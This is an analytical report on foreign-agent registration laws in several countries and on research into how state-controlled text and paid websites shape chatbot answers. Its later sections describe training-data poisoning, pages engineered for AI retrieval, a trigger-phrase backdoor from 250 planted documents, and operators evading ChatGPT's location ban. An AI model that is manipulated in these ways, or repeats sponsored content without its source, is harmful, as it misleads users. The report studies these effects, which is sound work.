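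Nebraska copied much of FARA, including its labels, but left out the exemptions for commercial and academic work. It also requires every business and nonprofit in the state to attest that it knows about the law and complies with it. In 2025, Florida banned many nonprofits from accepting money from countries of concern and created an "Honest Services Registry" for those willing to attest that no such source produces or influences their content. An organisation like Tenet, whose founders allegedly lied to their presenters, would probably have signed that attestation.

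Langton sets out three constitutional objections to the state registration laws. First, federal law might override these laws, because FARA already regulates foreign influence and the federal government conducts foreign policy. That depends partly on whether FARA covers lobbying on state policy for private foreign clients, which no court has settled. Second, the laws burden speech and petitions to the government, so a state may have to show that its law is narrowly drawn. Third, the laws may be too vague, since a company could have trouble knowing whether it has acted at an adversary's "request" when the law does not define the word.

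The speech objection is stronger here than it was in *Meese v. Keene*. In 1987 the Supreme Court accepted the label "political propaganda" partly because it read the statutory term as neutral. A state would struggle to argue that "hostile foreign principal" is neutral too. Langton expects Texas to face one of the first challenges, because its law not only requires disclosure but also forbids lobbyists to take an adversary's money.

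### Australia, Britain and Canada

Three other countries have passed registration laws since 2018, each with a different trigger.

Australia's Foreign Influence Transparency Scheme opened in December 2018. It covers people who lobby, publish or spend money to influence Australian politics on behalf of a foreign government, a foreign political organisation, or a company or person closely tied to one. Unlike FARA, it does not cover work for ordinary private companies. Both laws apply to every country, and under both a request from the foreign principal can be enough to require registration. After officials interpreted the Australian law broadly, former prime minister Kevin Rudd registered interviews with the BBC and other foreign public broadcasters in protest. The BBC entry probably told few Australians anything new about who runs the broadcaster.

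In March 2024 the parliamentary committee on intelligence and security found significant flaws in the scheme, concluded that it had not achieved its purpose and made 14 recommendations. Prosecutors had not brought a case under it by then. Rudd's entry suggests one reason the scheme fell short. People with nothing to hide will register even trivial contacts, but a covert agent has little to fear from staying off a register that nobody enforces.

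Britain's Foreign Influence Registration Scheme opened in July 2025 with a narrower trigger. A foreign state must direct the activity, and a polite request or a grant alone is not enough. For most countries the scheme covers only attempts to influence politics. A stricter tier, which began with Russia and Iran, covers almost anything a person does in Britain at those states' direction. Under the political tier, a public communication does not require registration if it already makes reasonably clear that it comes from the foreign power or was made at its direction, so publishers can label their content visibly instead of registering. Recognised news publishers are exempt from that tier.

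Canada passed its foreign influence registry law in June 2024. The law covers anyone who makes an arrangement with a foreign state, or a body tied to one, to influence Canadian politics or government by lobbying, publishing or spending money. An independent commissioner will run the register, which had still not opened at the start of 2026.

| Register | Trigger | Countries covered | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
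| United States (FARA, 1938) | Order, request, direction or control by any foreign principal | All | Registrations rose slightly in 2025; prosecutors narrowed criminal cases |
| Australia (2018) | Acting on behalf of a foreign government or a body tied to one | All | Parliamentary review found significant flaws in 2024 |
| Britain (2025) | Direction by a foreign state | All for political influence; Russia and Iran for almost all activity | Open since July 2025 |
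| Canada (law passed in 2024) | An arrangement with a foreign state or a body tied to one | All | Not yet open at the start of 2026 |

### When governments turn the laws on critics

Russia's government has often defended its foreign-agent law by comparing it with FARA. The first version, passed in 2012, applied to nonprofit organisations that received foreign money and engaged in loosely defined political activity. Days after RT's American company registered under FARA in 2017, Russia extended the law to foreign media, and it soon designated Voice of America and Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty. It later added individual journalists. Since December 2022, the authorities have needed to show only "foreign influence", not foreign funding.

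The Russian label shows how a disclosure rule can work as a punishment. The authorities required designated outlets to put a long notice in capital letters on every article and social media post. After they designated the independent news site Meduza in April 2021, most of its advertisers left, and it had to ask readers for donations. In June 2022 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that the law violated nonprofit organisations' freedom of association.

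In 2024, Georgia's ruling party passed a law requiring organisations and media outlets to register as "pursuing the interests of a foreign power" if more than 20 percent of their income came from abroad. Many independent groups there depend on European and American grants. After large protests and foreign criticism, the party passed a second law in 2025, which it presented as a direct translation of FARA.

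Defenders of FARA reply that these laws share its name but apply under different conditions. Under FARA, a foreign grant alone does not make a newspaper an agent. FARA's label is also comparatively neutral, and a registered agent can keep publishing. This is a good reply to comparisons with Russia's law and Georgia's first one, both of which treated foreign money as proof of foreign control. It does not work for Georgia's second law, whose wording is largely the same as FARA's. Those two laws still differ in the courts, prosecutors and traditions that limit how officials use a broad statute.

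Critics argue that those limits are weakening in the United States too. In September 2025 President Trump directed the FBI-led terrorism task forces to investigate nongovernmental organisations for FARA violations as part of a campaign against political violence. That December, 26 Republican state attorneys general asked the Department of Justice to investigate two climate groups. Saul Ewing found that no prosecutions had resulted from the order by the time of its review, but Mayer Brown warned that the statute's breadth makes it an appealing tool against people with unpopular foreign ties.

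A Florida case also troubles civil libertarians. In 2024 a jury acquitted three members of a Black socialist movement of acting as Russian agents but convicted them, and a fourth defendant, of conspiring to do so. The defendants received probation and community service. An appeals court upheld the convictions in August 2026, according to *US court upholds ‘Foreign Agents Registration’ law conviction* (2026) in The Militant, a socialist weekly. The Militant calls this a FARA case, but the charges came under section 951.

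In a similar rule for model providers, the trigger for disclosure would therefore matter more than the label. A rule triggered by foreign income would cover almost every large AI company, because they sell worldwide, and would let officials choose whom to pursue. Far fewer companies would be covered if the trigger were a specific instruction or payment to change a model's answers, which would also give officials less choice.

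### Do readers respond to a state-media label?

YouTube began labelling state-funded channels in 2018, and Facebook and Twitter followed in 2020. These were the companies' own labels, not FARA notices, but researchers could use them to study the effects of such notices.

In *State media warning labels can counteract the effects of foreign misinformation*, Nassetta and Gross (2020) showed people an RT video containing false information about an election. Some saw it with a label identifying RT's connection to the Russian government. The label reduced the video's effect on their beliefs, but only when it was too prominent to miss. A small notice like the one YouTube used was easy to overlook.

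*The Effects of Flagging Propaganda Sources on News Sharing* (Liang, Zhu and Li, 2022) examined 49,926 posts by 30 Chinese media accounts from before and after Twitter labelled such accounts as state-affiliated in August 2020. Sharing fell immediately and stayed lower, especially for political posts. But Twitter stopped recommending labelled accounts at the same time, so sharing may have fallen only because fewer people saw the posts.

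The same problem affects the evidence from 2023, when Twitter removed the labels. NewsGuard found that engagement with Russian, Chinese and Iranian state media accounts rose by 70 percent in the next 90 days, but Twitter had also relaxed its limits on recommending those accounts. Nassetta and Gross's experiment avoids this problem because every participant watched the video, whether or not it had a label.

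Disclosure rules are meant to help people judge what they read, and a drop in sharing doesn't quite show that they do. State media publish both accurate and false stories, so a reader who ignores everything with a label may miss accurate ones. To test whether labels improve judgement, an experiment would have to include true and false claims from the same state outlet and measure whether the label helped readers tell them apart.

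## 2023–2026: Evidence that state-controlled text changes what models say

YouTube could label a state-funded channel on the channel's page, but a chatbot's answer has no such page. A government can influence that answer by regulating the company behind the model or by filling the web with its own text. Regulation is easier to document because the law is public.

### China's content duty and DeepSeek

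Since 15 August 2023, China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* have required companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China to uphold the "Core Socialist Values". Among other things, their services must not generate content that incites subversion, undermines national unity or harms the nation's image.

The rules also cover how companies train their models. A provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating it, correct the model, for example by further training, and report to the authorities. A service that could sway public opinion needs a security assessment. Inspectors can ask where the training data came from and how workers labelled it, and a later standard specifies how companies should sample the data for prohibited material. Chinese officials can therefore demand much of what an outside auditor would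 want to know, but the measures do not require a provider to tell users that the law has shaped an answer.

The content duty applies only to services for the public in mainland China. Its literal wording does not require a Chinese company to give an American the same answer as a user in Shanghai. But if the company trains one model for everyone, users abroad will get the same behaviour unless the company removes it.

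In 2025 a select committee of the US House of Representatives reported that DeepSeek covertly manipulates its answers to fit Communist Party propaganda, as Chinese law requires. The committee is a political body, and its report was partly an argument for tighter export controls. The report's main figure, that the chatbot altered or suppressed 85 percent of its answers on sensitive topics, came from a post by a company that tests AI software. The committee also described a filter that deletes answers before users see them and a slant in the model itself. Users who download the model and run it independently can avoid the filter but not the slant. The committee complained that users are not told about any of this, but none of its recommendations would require telling them.

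Better evidence comes from tests of the models, including some by the US government. Waight and colleagues put the same political questions to DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's American model, GPT-4o. R1 gave the more pro-China answer 99 percent of the time in both English and Chinese. GPT-4o was more favourable to the United States, Germany and Britain. GPT-4o also judged the answers, which could have affected the scores, but probably not enough to explain such a large gap.

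This comparison cannot show how much of R1's slant comes from the law and how much from the Chinese text it was trained on. American models are more useful for that question, because their makers don't answer to Chinese regulators.

### Government scripts in the training data

The main work of Waight and colleagues, published in *Nature* in May 2026, consists of six studies that connect the text in a dataset to the answers of commercial chatbots. The researchers first collected text that they knew the Chinese state had written or chosen. They used 530,694 articles from commercial and party newspapers, published from 2012 to 2022, that some of them had traced to government scripts in earlier work. They added 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the political thought of Chinese leader Xi Jinping.

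They then searched for this text in CulturaX, a public training dataset drawn from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages that many developers use. Its Chinese part contains about 189 million documents. To compare two documents, they counted how often each sequence of five words occurred in each one and calculated

similarity = Σ aᵢbᵢ ⁄ (√Σ aᵢ² × √Σ bᵢ²),

where aᵢ and bᵢ are the counts of sequence *i* in the two documents. The result is 0 if the documents share no sequence and 1 if their counts are identical or proportional. The researchers treated 0.2 or more as a match. To check this threshold, they asked two assistants to read pairs that scored between 0.2 and 0.3. One assistant saw signs of copying in 86 percent of the pairs and the other in 95 percent. Most matching pages shared passages with a state article and were not full reprints.

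About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64 percent of the Chinese part. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3 to 24 percent, depending on the keyword. Pages about football or the weather matched at about the overall rate.

Waight and colleagues found that the matches outnumber copied Chinese Wikipedia text by about 12 to 1 when they searched for both in the same way. They also report a ratio of about 41 to 1, which is less fair because it compares copied passages from anywhere on the web with pages from Chinese Wikipedia alone.

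Official wording had spread well beyond the outlets that first printed it. Only 12.2 percent of the matching documents came from a known government or news website, compared with 7.6 percent of all the Chinese documents. The researchers checked for government addresses and 3,383 Chinese news sites, so they may have missed some, but the ten websites with the most matches included a biotechnology company's site, a machine manufacturer's site and a site for reading fiction.

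CulturaX is public, but OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish their training data and may filter out some of these pages, so in the second study Waight and colleagues looked for traces of the text in the models themselves. They chose 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of the state articles and about as many typical of other Chinese web pages. They gave each model the first ten words of each phrase and asked for the rest, counting the phrase as memorised if changing fewer than 40 percent of the characters would turn the model's ending into the real one.

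The models completed between 3 and almost 10 percent of the state phrases, at least as high a rate as for the ordinary ones. Models memorise only a little of their training data, so even a low rate suggests that the phrases were in it. To test whether the state phrases were simply easier to guess, the researchers looked up how each opening continued elsewhere in CulturaX. The state phrases were harder to guess, since only 6 percent of their openings had a single continuation, compared with 44 percent of the ordinary ones, many of which were copyright notices and disclaimers. But a model that can finish a slogan doesn't necessarily agree with it, so this study provides little evidence about the models' opinions.

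### Adding state text to a model

Waight and colleagues tested whether such text changes a model's answers by giving extra pretraining to Llama 2 13B, an openly available model from Meta that had seen very little Chinese. Ideally, they would have trained a large model twice, with and without the text, but that was too expensive. They trained separate copies of Llama on three collections of Chinese text, fine-tuned them all on the same English instructions, and asked them 144 questions about China. They used GPT-4o to judge whether each answer was more favourable to the Chinese government than the answer of a copy without the extra text.

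After retraining on 6,400 examples of scripted news, the model gave the more favourable answer almost 80 percent of the time when questioned in Chinese. If the extra text had made no difference, the figure would have been about 50 percent.

The other two collections show how much of this effect came from the scripts. One contained unscripted articles from state-controlled newspapers, which the researchers matched to the scripted ones by broad topic, year and length. The other contained general Chinese web pages of similar length, excluding any that closely resembled the state text. Both made the model more favourable, but less than the scripted news did. The answers to one question after 64,000 examples illustrate the differences.

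| Extra text | What it helps to rule out | "Is China an autocracy?" |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | Yes |
| Scripted news | – | No, it is a democracy |
| Unscripted news from state-controlled papers | That any Chinese news on these topics has the same effect | No, it has a hybrid system |
| General Chinese web pages | That any Chinese text has the same effect | Yes, under Communist Party leadership |

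Not every question separated the models so neatly. Asked whether Chinese local elections are fair, all four versions said yes, some with reservations.

The unscripted articles also came from state-controlled newspapers, so the gap between the two kinds of news measures the effect of scripting, not of state control as a whole. The experiment may also overstate the effect on a commercial model. Text added late in training tends to influence a model more, and here the state text came after everything else in pretraining. A commercial provider would mix it with far more material. The effect also shrank when the researchers fine-tuned the model in Chinese. It appeared again in a newer model, Llama 3.1, so it wasn't peculiar to Llama 2. Waight and colleagues describe the experiment as evidence of a plausible mechanism, which seems right.

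### The same question in two languages

The retrained Llama models' answers changed most when the questions were in Chinese, and somewhat less in Japanese, which shares many characters with Chinese. If commercial models have learned from the same kind of text, they should also describe China's government more favorably in Chinese than in English.

To test this, Waight and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 the same political questions in Chinese and English. They translated the answers so that nine research assistants could compare each pair in one language without knowing the language of the original question. On questions about China, the assistants judged the answer to the Chinese-language question more favourable 75.3 percent of the time. On questions about other countries, the figure was 52.8 percent, close to chance, though the assistants clearly tended to favour the Chinese answer on some of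 these questions and the English answer on others.

The researchers then used a language model as the judge so they could test more chatbots. Asking in Chinese produced the more favourable answer about China 69 percent of the time for Claude Sonnet, 73 percent for GPT-3.5, 84 percent for GPT-4o and 88 percent for Claude Opus. Each company's larger model showed this effect more often. For several models, asking in Chinese also produced more favourable answers about Russia and North Korea.

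A fifth study found the same pattern using questions from real users, including 822 from a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. The researchers estimate that only 1.7 percent of the Chinese-language conversations in that collection concerned Chinese politics. About half of the political conversations they sampled were requests for text such as school essays and work documents, so some of the slant may reach people who never used the chatbot.

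These comparisons measure the gap between answers in two languages, not how far either answer is from the truth. The English answers could be too harsh on China, the Chinese ones too kind, or both. State media may not explain the whole gap either. People who write in Chinese may be more sympathetic to China for other reasons, and a company may fine-tune its model differently in each language. The Llama experiment makes state text a more likely explanation, but nobody outside the companies can check this by retraining a commercial model without that text.

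### Thirty-seven countries

China could be a special case, so the sixth study covered 37 other countries. In each, at least 70 percent of the national language's speakers lived inside the country, so local media probably supply much of the text in that language. Waight and colleagues asked four models about each country's leaders and institutions in both that language and English. They compared the results with each country's score on the World Press Freedom Index from Reporters Without Borders.

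Where the press was less free, the models tended to describe the country more favourably in the local language than in English. In the freest countries there was little difference, or the local-language answers were slightly harsher. The pattern remained with other measures of media freedom, and mostly remained when the researchers replaced English with Spanish or Chinese. It generally disappeared when they asked about the United States or China instead of the country itself, which is evidence against the idea that models simply give more favourable answers in some languages regardless of the subject.

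The study shows only a correlation. Countries without a free press differ from Sweden or Estonia in many other ways, including how much text they put online. Only six of the 37 countries were in the index's worst category, among them India, Vietnam and Turkmenistan, whose media systems have little in common. The researchers acknowledge that the results of each of the six studies could have other explanations, but they argue that state control of the media explains all the results together better than any alternative.

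### Newer models

Waight and colleagues ran most of these tests on models from 2023 and 2024, which companies have since replaced. They repeated three of the studies on models available when the paper appeared in 2026. Messing, a co-author who led this work and joined Google DeepMind after *Nature* accepted the paper, reports that the main findings held. Every newer model gave more pro-government answers about China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. Across 38 countries, lower press freedom tended to go with more pro-government answers (a correlation of −0.89, where −1 is a perfect linear relationship). DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most favourable to China of nine models in both languages, and used official phrases such as "whole-process people's democracy" even in English.

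The newer models also completed far more of the state phrases. *Memorization Evidence*, a page on the project's website, lists ten of these models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The researchers had to change their instructions for them because some responded with English commentary instead of continuing the Chinese text. They also allowed longer answers. These changes could explain part of the increase, although larger models generally memorise more.

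### How much of the web is state media?

For *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) searched FineWeb, another public training dataset drawn from Common Crawl, for pages from state media websites. They collected 118 million articles in 114 languages and named the collection WorldStateMedia. Their definition of state media includes public broadcasters such as the BBC, so they used the State Media Monitor database to separate editorially independent outlets from controlled ones.

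In the English part, the share of state media pages that came from controlled outlets rose from 39 percent in 2013 to 93 percent in 2025. But state media of all kinds made up only 0.36 percent of English pages in 2013 and 0.19 percent in 2025. The controlled outlets' share rose at first because they published more, but the steep rise after 2024 came mainly from independent outlets blocking the programs that collect web pages. Paywalls also shift retrieval toward controlled outlets because, as FDD explains, chatbots tend to send users to pages they can open.

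The labels matter too. The United States was the largest source of English state media pages, with 15.7 million, ahead of Russia with 8.3 million. In 2025, State Media Monitor reclassified the American government's international broadcasters as controlled. They include Radio Free Europe, which the CIA once secretly funded. Li and colleagues applied the 2025 labels to every year, but the controlled share also rises with the 2022 labels, from 33 to 82 percent, so the trend doesn't depend on that choice.

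State media make up much more of the available text in some smaller languages: 17.8 percent of pages in Uyghur, 8.3 percent in Turkmen and 7.8 percent in Belarusian. In Chinese, Li and colleagues found only 0.2 percent, far below the 1.64 percent that Waight and colleagues found earlier. The two studies used different datasets and methods. Li and colleagues counted pages on state outlets' own websites, while Waight and colleagues counted copied wording wherever it appeared, so a search by website address can miss most of a government's text.

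Li and colleagues also tested retrieval. They asked four models, in the claimants' languages, which country each of 251 disputed territories belongs to, and supplied articles from the claimants' state media. Articles from one country's state media moved the answers towards that country's claim, and English-language articles for foreign audiences had the strongest effect. With articles from all the claimants, the models' answers were more consistent across languages.

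State media reduced the models' accuracy in eight of 16 settings and improved it in two, whereas Wikipedia articles improved it in seven of eight. But the correct answers also came from Wikipedia, which gave its articles an advantage. The models were older, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1. In the state media tests, they also received no other sources, while a chatbot searching the web would usually find some.

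### The Pravda network

The Pravda network is a group of pro-Kremlin websites that publish enormous numbers of articles, many with the help of AI. Researchers at the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) think its operators almost certainly want to influence language models. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline*, from April 2026, reports that Common Crawl had archived about 40,000 pages from the network's English site by November 2025, up from 37 a year earlier. That many pages would be 0.002 percent of a single monthly crawl, which contains about two billion.

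Nobody can yet tell from this count whether the pages changed a model. DFRLab tested Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model whose training data ends in December 2023, before Pravda published most of its articles. The researchers could therefore test only older material. They gave the model the opening of an article and checked whether it continued with the original text.

Common Crawl had archived an RT article about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine at least 17 times, and the model reproduced it almost word for word. The model reproduced nothing from Reliable Russian News, part of a separate Russian operation, although Common Crawl held nearly 10,000 of that site's pages. Meta filters its data before training, which may be why. A Chinese network called Glassbridge mostly failed because its pages load their text with a script that Common Crawl's software does not run, so the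 archived pages were empty. But the model did reproduce a press release from China's state broadcaster that the network had carried in plain text.

DFRLab's evidence supports a more cautious conclusion than its claim that training data "has already been compromised" and that the Pravda pages will almost certainly skew future models. Some state material gets through providers' filters and some does not, and a model that can recite the RT article might still dispute the article's claims when a user asks about them. The report also cites an experiment in which 250 planted documents were enough to make a large model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, but that is much simpler than changing what the model says about a war.

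Pravda's operators appear to want to influence models through their training, but nobody has yet shown that this has happened. There is much stronger evidence that China's newspapers have influenced models, though little sign that anyone intended them to.

### What could a rule require if nobody paid?

Waight and colleagues believe that the influence they found has so far been "indirect and unintentional", and they worry that governments will now try to exert it deliberately. If nobody pays a model provider or asks it for anything, neither FARA nor section 317 offers a template for requiring the provider to disclose this influence.

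Lawmakers could instead require providers to identify text from government and state media websites in their training data. That would be fairly cheap, but it would miss most of the material, because about 88 percent of the matching documents came from other sites or from sites the researchers did not recognise. One of the top websites listed belongs to a biotechnology company, which may not know that its pages contain official wording.

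A provider could search for the wording itself, as the first of the six studies did, but it would need copies of the scripts, and governments don't publish a list of them. Researchers had to pick the Chinese scripts out of about 10 million newspaper articles. Even with a good list, a match shows only that two pages share text. The match could come from a newspaper that reprints an official statement or from a critic who quotes it at length.

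Since a provider cannot tell which answers state-controlled text has influenced, a notice about the model as a whole is more realistic than one beside each answer. A provider could publish, for each major language, how much of its training text on political subjects matches known state material, and how the model's answers differ between languages. It would need to publish both because, as Waight and colleagues point out, a company could hide the differences by secretly translating every question into English, which would leave the state text in the training data.

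A disclosure rule would also have to specify which governments' text counts. Waight and colleagues found signs that official vaccination schedules influence models much as state news does, and few people would want a warning about those. Limiting the rule to state-controlled media would exclude the schedules, but the rule would then depend on a list of outlets like State Media Monitor's, which reclassified America's own broadcasters in 2025. A government that drew up the list would have an interest in leaving its own broadcasters off.

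Providers might prefer to delete state text so that they have less to disclose. They could probably do this in Chinese without losing too much text, but deleting every state media page in Uyghur would remove more than a sixth of FineWeb's Uyghur text, including pages from independent outlets. Deletion also would not address censorship, because crawlers cannot collect articles that censors kept off the web.

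## 2025–2026: Registered foreign agents write for chatbots

As far as anyone knows, nobody paid to put China's state newspapers into a model's training data, so investigators have no contract to find. But Israel has hired American firms to write web pages for chatbots to retrieve. FARA, a disclosure law from the 1930s, requires those firms to register and label their pages, so their work is a good test of whether the law's disclosures still reach the audience.

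### The Clock Tower X contract

Israel's foreign ministry reached Clock Tower X through the government's advertising agency and the German branch of Havas. Responsible Statecraft dates the draft contract to 27 August 2025, and Parscale registered the firm under FARA on 18 September. The stated purpose was a nationwide U.S. campaign to combat antisemitism.

Much of the contract concerns ordinary online publicity. According to *Israel's New U.S. Influence Campaigns Target TikTok, Churches, and ChatGPT* (Shaw, 2025), the firm had to produce at least 100 videos, graphics, audio pieces and texts a month, plus 5,000 variants, mostly for young people's platforms such as TikTok. It had to buy 50 million advertising views a month and work Israel's messages into the outlets of Salem Media, a conservative Christian company where Parscale is chief strategy officer. The firm also promised websites that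 would deliver "GPT framing results on GPT conversations". (GPT is the type of model behind ChatGPT.) The Washington Examiner found that the contract makes "sentiment movement" among the audience a measure of the firm's performance.

Havas first agreed to pay $1.5 million a month for four months, or $6 million. Poulson reports in *Israel expanded propaganda contract with Trump's former campaign manager* that a filing on 26 December raised the contract's value to $9 million. In June 2026, Clock Tower X (2026) filed a new agreement worth $4.5 million a month from April to October, or $31.5 million in total.

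Drop Site News's total of $46.5 million is the sum of those three amounts. But Poulson and Sludge's *How Trump's Former Digital Guru Is Shaping AI Narratives About Iran* (2026) both describe the $9 million as an expansion of the original $6 million. If so, the first $6 million should count only once, and the total is $40.5 million. Neither total can be read as the price of influencing chatbots, because the June agreement describes every monthly payment as "Digital Advertising" and gives no separate amount for the websites.

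Poulson counted nine brands in the firm's filings, and the Washington Examiner later counted 11 websites. Each has its own theme. Econora covers trade, Justorium covers law, Paxpoint covers peace agreements, and Fact Signal presents itself as a fact-checker. The firm designed the sites with help from Market Brew, a search-modelling company in which it invests. Axios reported that the team built an imitation AI platform and tested which pages it would pick up. Pages with solid sources, a factual tone and a tight structure did best.

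Market Brew's founder, Scott Stouffer, told Axios that nobody can persuade an AI system directly, and that the work only makes a client's facts "eligible" for retrieval. But a sponsor can pay for all the qualities he was aiming for, which careful readers also use to decide whether to trust a page.

### The Hanover Institute

Piro signed its agreement with Havas on 30 April 2026. When it registered in June, it listed websites among its planned outlets but had not yet decided which ones. The Hanover Institute's site began publishing on 6 August. By 14 August it had published 124 reports, including 73 in two days, totalling more than 560,000 words, according to a Guardian count summarised in *124 reports in nine days* (Wullman, 2026).

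The reports have no bylines. 404 Media ran three of them through an AI-writing detector, which attributed everything except the bibliographies to AI. Responsible Statecraft ran 12 through a different detector, which flagged 11 as AI-written with high confidence and one with moderate confidence. Such detectors make mistakes, but these two gave similar results. The website hosting the reports has an llms.txt file, which helps language models read it.

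Almost every headline is a question that someone might type into a chatbot. Hanover Institute's *Is Israel Committing War Crimes in Gaza?* (2026) opens by stating that no court has entered a verdict, a point the Guardian found in 20 of the 124 reports. The statement is accurate, but judges at the International Criminal Court issued arrest warrants for Netanyahu and his former defence minister in 2024, and a writer with a different sponsor might have opened with those warrants.

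The selection is clearer in Hanover Institute's *Do Large Language Models Have Racial Bias?* (2026), which draws most of its comparisons between chatbots from a single study whose title describes it as "Arab-Centric" testing. The report discusses antisemitism at length but mentions Arabs only in its bibliography. Its opening paragraph gives a success rate of 0 to 76 percent for attempts to provoke biased answers, depending on the model, with an average of 75.7 percent across eight kinds of bias. The range covers only antisemitic content, which becomes clear only later in the report. A chatbot that summarised only the opening would confidently repeat both figures as if they measured the same thing.

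The site is nevertheless unusually open about its sponsor. The Jerusalem Post (2026) found that it discloses its government funding and, for that reason, does not claim to be "independent, nonpartisan or neutral". A notice at the foot of each page names Piro, Havas and the Israeli advertising agency.

The filings are less informative about what the money bought. Reporters have put the project's cost at both $100,000 and $900,000 because Piro filed two work orders. The $900,000 order paid for a "Digital Storytelling Pilot", including $400,000 for video production, and the $100,000 order paid for a "Fact-Based Content Initiative" on behalf of the foreign ministry. The Jerusalem Post points out that the documents do not tie either sum to Hanover alone or name Hanover's researchers. Calcalist's *Israel is trying to shape what AI chatbots say about Gaza* (2026) reports that a startup called Res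 built and ran the site.

Responsible Statecraft noticed that Piro's agreement also leaves out the aim of influencing AI. Piro's co-founder, Daniel Rosenberg, told Politico that the firm was putting accurate facts on the public record. A month earlier, he had advertised on LinkedIn that Piro could shape how chatbots tell a client's story. Someone who read only the register would learn who was paying Piro but not its method.

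### Where the notice gets lost

When the Washington Examiner asked Parscale about the websites, he replied, "You didn't 'uncover' anything", because his firm's activities were "explicitly disclosed in our FARA filings". He also denied running a foreign influence campaign, arguing that the material agreed with American policy.

His second argument is irrelevant to disclosure, since FARA also covers work for friendly governments. His first is much stronger, because Clock Tower X registered, filed its contracts and labelled its pages, and the reporters who criticised it relied on those filings. But the labels and filings inform only people who visit the pages or search the register, and the firm designed the sites for an audience that wouldn't do either.

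A chatbot can drop the notice at several points before it answers. Its search tool often gives the model only a cleaned-up copy of a page or a few passages from it. Software that cleans web pages tends to discard headers and footers, which mostly contain menus and copyright lines. On Hanover's pages, the notice sits below a newsletter form and a long list of topics. If the tool selects passages that match the question, it is unlikely to pick a sentence about Havas Media Germany for a question about Gaza. A model that receives the notice may still leave it out when it condenses several pages into one paragraph.

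The publisher's name is more likely to appear in the chatbot's answer. A chatbot that attributes a figure to "the Hanover Institute for Public Policy" has named its source correctly, but most users will assume that source is a think tank. The citation then makes the figure more persuasive without revealing who paid for it.

When Drop Site News asked five chatbots for the latest news from Paxpoint, one of Clock Tower X's sites, Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini mentioned that the site worked on Israel's behalf, while Perplexity and Microsoft's Copilot did not. This was an easy test because the question named the site, so the chatbots were likely to describe it. Most people have never heard of Paxpoint and ask about the war or the alliance instead.

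### Do chatbots cite these sites?

Reporters who tried to find out got conflicting results. In Hanover's case, Politico ran the earliest test, and Novara Media, a left-wing British outlet, tried to repeat it. *Israel Is Trying to Game ChatGPT Results About Gaza and the IDF* (Midlane, 2026) describes Novara's attempt.

| Who tested | Whose pages | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Examiner | Clock Tower X | Could not get ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude to cite them |
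| Axios | Clock Tower X | A ChatGPT search using one site's own language cited none |
| Drop Site News | Clock Tower X | One chatbot gave a site as its top source; Copilot also cited the sites |
| Politico, as reported by Calcalist | Hanover | ChatGPT and Perplexity cited it |
| The Jerusalem Post | Hanover | Perplexity relied on it heavily; Claude and Gemini did not cite it; Grok gave no sources |
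| Novara Media, as reported by Midlane | Hanover | ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity did not use it |

Midlane attributes the account of the first successful Hanover test to Piro, which would make it a claim by the company selling the service. But Calcalist and The Jerusalem Post both attribute the account to Politico.

These results can all be correct. Suppose a chatbot cites one of the sites in a tenth of its answers on relevant subjects. If each answer is independent, a reporter who asks ten questions has about a 35 percent chance (0.9¹⁰) of seeing no citation. Finding no citation in a handful of attempts is therefore weak evidence that chatbots ignore the sites. A single citation shows that a chatbot can cite the sites, but not how often it does.

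The wording of the question probably matters too. The Jerusalem Post asked Perplexity, "Is the IDF the most moral army?", which is almost the headline of a Hanover report. A search tool will favour a page whose title repeats the question, as the publisher intended, but a user who asked about civilian deaths in different words might get quite different sources.

Timing could explain some of the rest. The Washington Examiner and Axios ran their tests before Drop Site did, so search tools had less time to find the pages. Providers also adjust their systems. Anthropic told the Washington Examiner that Claude's results can vary because it relies on outside companies to search the web, and that Anthropic reviews cases in which low-quality sources appear and tries to make them rarer. Press coverage of a site may prompt such a review, so a later reporter could fail to reproduce a result that was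 accurate a week earlier.

Claims about training are harder to support. Responsible Statecraft summarised Drop Site's investigation as finding that Copilot and Gemini had been "successfully trained" on Parscale's websites. Drop Site did examine training data as well as chatbot answers, and the disinformation experts who reviewed its analysis thought the campaign was working. But outsiders cannot inspect all the data Google or Microsoft uses for training, and a chatbot that cites a page has usually just retrieved it. The citations are good evidence that some of the sites reach users through retrieval, but they do not show that the models themselves have changed.

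They also do not show that anyone has changed their mind. Axios noted that 60 percent of Americans had an unfavourable view of Israel in a recent Pew survey, up from 53 percent a year earlier. Public opinion responds mainly to events, so this does not prove that the campaign failed, but there is no sign so far of the "sentiment movement" the contract calls for.

### The Burke Institute had no notice

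In August 2026 OpenAI exposed a rather similar website, the International Burke Institute, which carried no sponsor's notice. The site calls itself an "expert community" and gives a street address in Israel. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes how the company came across it.

OpenAI's investigators began with AI-generated social media posts. The people behind them gave ChatGPT instructions in Russian, hid their location to get around OpenAI's ban on Russian users, and told the chatbot to remove linguistic clues that they were Russian. Many of the posts promoted the institute. On the institute's website, the investigators found reports attacking France, Germany and the European Union, and a "sovereignty index" that portrayed Russia favourably.

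They also checked 36 articles linked to the institute's experts and found the originals of 34 elsewhere online. The site credited one article, originally from the Migration Policy Institute, to an Australian professor of food science. Another page referred to Germany's "Svetofor coalition". Germans called their former government the traffic-light coalition, after its parties' colours, and *svetofor* is Russian for a traffic light. The text was therefore probably machine-translated from Russian or a related language.

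The site listed famous scholars, including Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) found in *OpenAI bans pro-Russia ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content* that it also listed experts who had died before the institute existed. One author learned from the reporter that the site was using her name.

The institute says it is a legitimate think tank and argues, correctly, that other people's use of its publications does not prove cooperation or funding. OpenAI judged it very likely that the accounts originated in Russia, but it did not identify a payment or a government agency behind them. It also found signs that a few real people in Israel may have represented the institute at conferences, but could not determine how they were connected to the operators. The evidence that people in Russia secretly promoted the site is strong, but it is incomplete on whether the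 Russian state sponsors the site.

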